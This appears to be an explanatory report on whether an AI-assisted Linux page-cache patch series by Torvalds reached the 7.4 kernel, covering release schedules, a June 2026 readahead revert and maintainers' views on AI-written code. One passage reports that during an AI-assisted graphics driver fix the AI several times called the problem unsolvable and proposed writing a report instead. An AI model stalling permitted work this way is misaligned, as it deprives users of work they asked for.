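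Maldonado's *Linux 7.4 abre su merge window con 6.753 cambios integrados* (2026) reported on 24 October that Torvalds was considering extending the merge window by a week because of a family holiday. He does not seem to have done so. On 1 November, just before 7.4-rc1, Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quoted a count of 19,671 commits, the most on record. The second release candidate followed a week later.

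| Date in 2026 | Kernel release | The October series |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October | 7.3-rc6 is the latest test version | Torvalds commits the eight patches to his branch |
| 18 October (probable) | 7.3 comes out and the 7.4 merge window opens | No known posting to the mailing lists |
| 1 November | The window closes with 7.4-rc1 | No known merge |
| 8 November | 7.4-rc2 | No known merge |
| 22–23 November | 7.4-rc4 | No known merge |
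| 29–30 November | 7.4-rc5 | No known merge |
| 5 December | 7.4 is still in testing | Probably still only in the branch |

The last two release candidates were large but consisted mainly of fixes, according to *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4* (González, 2026) and, a week later, *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones* (González, 2026).

A speedup could still be merged after the merge window ended. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds left some code out of rc1 because he was busy and the release was already enormous, then added it to rc2. Phoronix (2026) also reported that rc2 would include a change that made the FAT32 filesystem up to 162 times faster in some cases. But changing one filesystem puts far fewer users at risk than changing when the kernel can reuse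 the memory behind every cached file.

If 7.4 has seven release candidates, as 7.3 apparently did, it will come out on 20 December. The merge window for 7.5, the next normal opportunity to merge the October series, would then run until about 3 January 2027.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that the patches stayed out of 7.4 is indirect. Kernel Dispatch's overview for 19–20 October covers crash dumps, faster file opening and repairs to the XFS filesystem. Its overview for 25–26 October, in *Linux kernel daily* (2026), is mostly about network filesystems. Neither mentions cached reads without a reference. But these summaries cover only part of the merge window. The site's weekly briefing, *Linux mainline* (2026), draws on 2,294 commits that its editors considered meaningful, about 12 percent of all commits in the window.

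Phoronix's headlines from 5 to 10 November mention several changes intended for 7.5, including faster encryption on AMD processors and a way for programs to learn whether a file uses the kernel's finer-grained timestamps. They don't mention the October series. Its absence is only weak evidence about whether 7.5 would include it, because developers had almost two months left to prepare changes for that release.

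The lack of news about a merge is more informative, because several sites covered the branch within days of its publication, when it was only an experiment. Torvalds merging his own AI-written patches into mainline would have been a bigger story, especially in a merge window that journalists were already linking to AI. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*, reported that Torvalds thought AI might not be the only reason for the window's size.

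The commit history of `mm/filemap.c`, the file that contains the read code, would show whether the patches were merged. If they are in 7.4, the history at any 7.4 tag should contain the commit "mm: read from the page cache without folio references". Morton would probably also mention the series in his memory-management pull request for 7.4, as he mentioned Chi Zhiling's much smaller speedup in his request for 7.3. The patches probably stayed out, but this is not certain without confirmation from either source.

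The absence of a mailing-list posting is weaker evidence, because Torvalds controls mainline and could merge his own branch without sending it to Morton first. He would normally want the memory-management developers to review a change this size, though.

The schedule alone made a merge in 7.4 unlikely. Even a small, urgent fix to the same file took 24 days to be merged that summer, according to the Linux kernel stable tree. A mistake in the page cache's index could put a folio in the wrong place, and programs in production occasionally crashed because their code was a page away from where it belonged. Hugh Dickins wrote the fix on 28 July, Morton applied it on 5 August, and Torvalds pulled it on 21 August. The October series appeared only eight days before the 7.4 merge window opened and 22 days before it closed, and it still had a list of unsolved problems.

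Rudra mentioned that the window may also have been crowded because developers expected 7.4 to become the next long-term support release, which maintainers keep repairing for years. That gives developers a reason to hurry their work in, but it is a reason to delay an experimental change to memory reuse, since maintainers would also have to repair any mistake in the long-term version.

### Technical arguments for and against merging

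No memory-management maintainer is known to have said publicly whether the October series should be merged. Their positions on earlier proposals give some idea of how they might first respond to it.

Hildenbrand would be the most natural supporter, since he had asked for folios to be freed under RCU before anyone optimized short reads. Delaying the reuse of cached memory could also make other code safer as well as speed up reads, and the safety argument does not depend on Torvalds's benchmark. While looking through the kernel's history in October 2025, Torvalds found many more places than he expected that raise a folio's count first and check afterwards. With the delay, a folio found in this way could no longer belong to a new owner, provided that the lookup and the check happened inside one RCU read section.

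Wilcox had rejected the same idea because too much memory might be waiting for reuse. The 2 GB test partly addresses this concern, but only for one system. Dickins and Chinner had complained that a special path for a rare workload takes too much mental effort. The reading code in the October series is simpler than Shutsemau's, so their complaint applies more to the code that frees memory, where every developer would have to remember the delay.

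These objections can all be tested or addressed in code. Morton, who would normally decide whether to take the series, has no known position on it. How he handled a slowdown in June 2026 shows what he and the other reviewers might ask for.

### The June 2026 readahead revert

The precedent concerns readahead, in which the kernel reads the next part of a file from disk before a program asks for it. A program can map all or part of a file into its memory and read it there. When the program reached a page that was not in the cache, the kernel used to fetch nearby pages too, including some beyond the end of the mapped part. A change to `mm/filemap.c` made the kernel stop at the end of that part, so that it would not load data the program had not mapped.

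In the April 2026 review, a developer had already warned that the change would slow down programs that read in order through a mapping split into several pieces, but thought such programs were rare and already slow. A reviewer agreed and added that they would soon find out if that assumption was wrong.

In June, Intel's kernel test robot reported a slowdown in a benchmark of SVT-AV1, a video encoder. The benchmark mapped its input file one frame at a time. Before the change, the kernel could start loading the next frame while the encoder was still working on the current one. With the change, the kernel stopped at the end of the current frame, which would leave the encoder waiting for the disk at each new frame.

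On 19 June, Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory-management developer and reviewer, proposed removing the change first and deciding later whether the approach made sense (Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH mm-hotfixses] Revert "mm*). He called the regression significant but gave no percentage.

Morton thought the revert might make the kernel worse overall. He saw avoiding unneeded readahead as clearly desirable and perhaps even a bug fix, and was unsure that anyone cared about "whatever the heck that test case was doing". He put the revert in mm-unstable, his tree for changes still under test, and asked whether anyone would analyse the benchmark. Wilcox answered that Suren Baghdasaryan, another developer, had already done so.

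The others divided over how much the benchmark mattered, but not over what to do:

- Stoakes said that it represented a real use and that there were probably more like it. He also doubted that the change counted as a bug fix, since the kernel had always read ahead that way with no reported bugs.
- Falcato found the encoder's use of mappings "a little suspicious" but expected other programs to read files in chunks the same way. He thought the change might need substantial rework.
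- Baghdasaryan considered frame-by-frame mapping questionable and did not want the kernel to encourage it, but he understood the reasons for the revert.
- Wilcox pointed out that a well-tuned program can switch automatic readahead off and request its data itself. By implication, the automatic version exists for programs that are not well tuned, such as this one.

The Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/mm/filemap.c, branch v7.2-rc3* (2026) shows that Morton committed the revert on 21 June, with Hildenbrand's approval and reviews from Falcato and Wilcox, and that Torvalds merged it on 23 June. Kara and Stoakes were still discussing the matter on 22 June.

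One automated benchmark was enough to get a sensible change removed, even though two of the developers involved doubted that the benchmark deserved the attention. The same people would review the October series. The slowdowns predicted for that series involve more common habits than mapping a video frame by frame, including the normal practice of reading a file into newly allocated memory.

The comparison is limited because a threefold gain for some users may justify a small loss for others, while the readahead change mainly avoided unnecessary reading. But Stoakes could undo the readahead change with a single patch and one merge conflict. The October series changes how the kernel frees memory, and it would be harder to remove once other code relied on the delay. Maintainers therefore have a stronger reason than they had in June to ask for broad measurements before merging it.

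### Objections to AI-written code

The dispute over AI-written code is separate from the technical concerns about the October series. A reviewer who dislikes AI-written code would object to the series even if it caused no slowdowns, and other reviewers would still want the KASAN test.

Willison (2026) quotes Torvalds as saying that he recognizes some people really dislike AI, but that as the top-level maintainer he is willing to "absolutely put my foot down" on this subject. Torvalds has also said that the project makes decisions mainly on technical merit and not out of fear of new tools.

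Torvalds's fix for the Intel Xe graphics driver in August shows that AI assistance alone does not keep a patch out of Linux. He wrote that the AI did much of the tedious work, although he had to keep pushing it because it several times called the problem unsolvable and proposed writing a report instead. He also let it write the commit message. It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* reported that the one-line fix took 18 restarts of the machine and expected it in Linux 7.3 and older supported versions. Daily.dev reported that other developers' fixes made with Claude Code and GitHub Copilot were already on their way into 7.1-rc5. These fixes were all much easier to check than a new rule for reusing memory.

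Some maintainers have been less enthusiastic. LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025) quotes McKenney as "not yet seeing an option that brings us much joy" for putting AI-generated source code into the kernel. He maintains RCU, so his opinion of the October series would be influential. But he made the remark the year before, about AI code in general, and he was also the person who most wanted someone to try delayed freeing.

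The most practical objection is that the series takes up reviewers' time. On 10 November Phoronix reported that Stoakes was giving up some of his reviewing roles because AI had caused a flood of patches. Torvalds's series didn't cause that flood, and one series with a candid list of faults is easier to review than many careless ones. But it still needs attention from the small group of memory-management experts who have the least time to spare, and this could delay it even if the patches are good.

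### The disclosure rule

Kernel developers record AI assistance with an "Assisted-by:" line in the commit message. This line is separate from the sign-off, in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. In September, Constantin (2026) noted in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the tag could have answered Torvalds's joking question of whether AI was responsible for the size of that release candidate. Anyone can search the kernel's history for the tag and count the results, although the count would miss AI-assisted commits that lack it.

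The maintainers have reportedly agreed to drop the requirement and ask for an explanation in the cover letter instead, which would make such counts much less reliable. It is not confirmed that the kernel's written rules now reflect that agreement.

Torvalds's disclosure gives more detail than a tag would. Rudra and Linuxiac both describe this statement, but neither mentions an "Assisted-by:" line.
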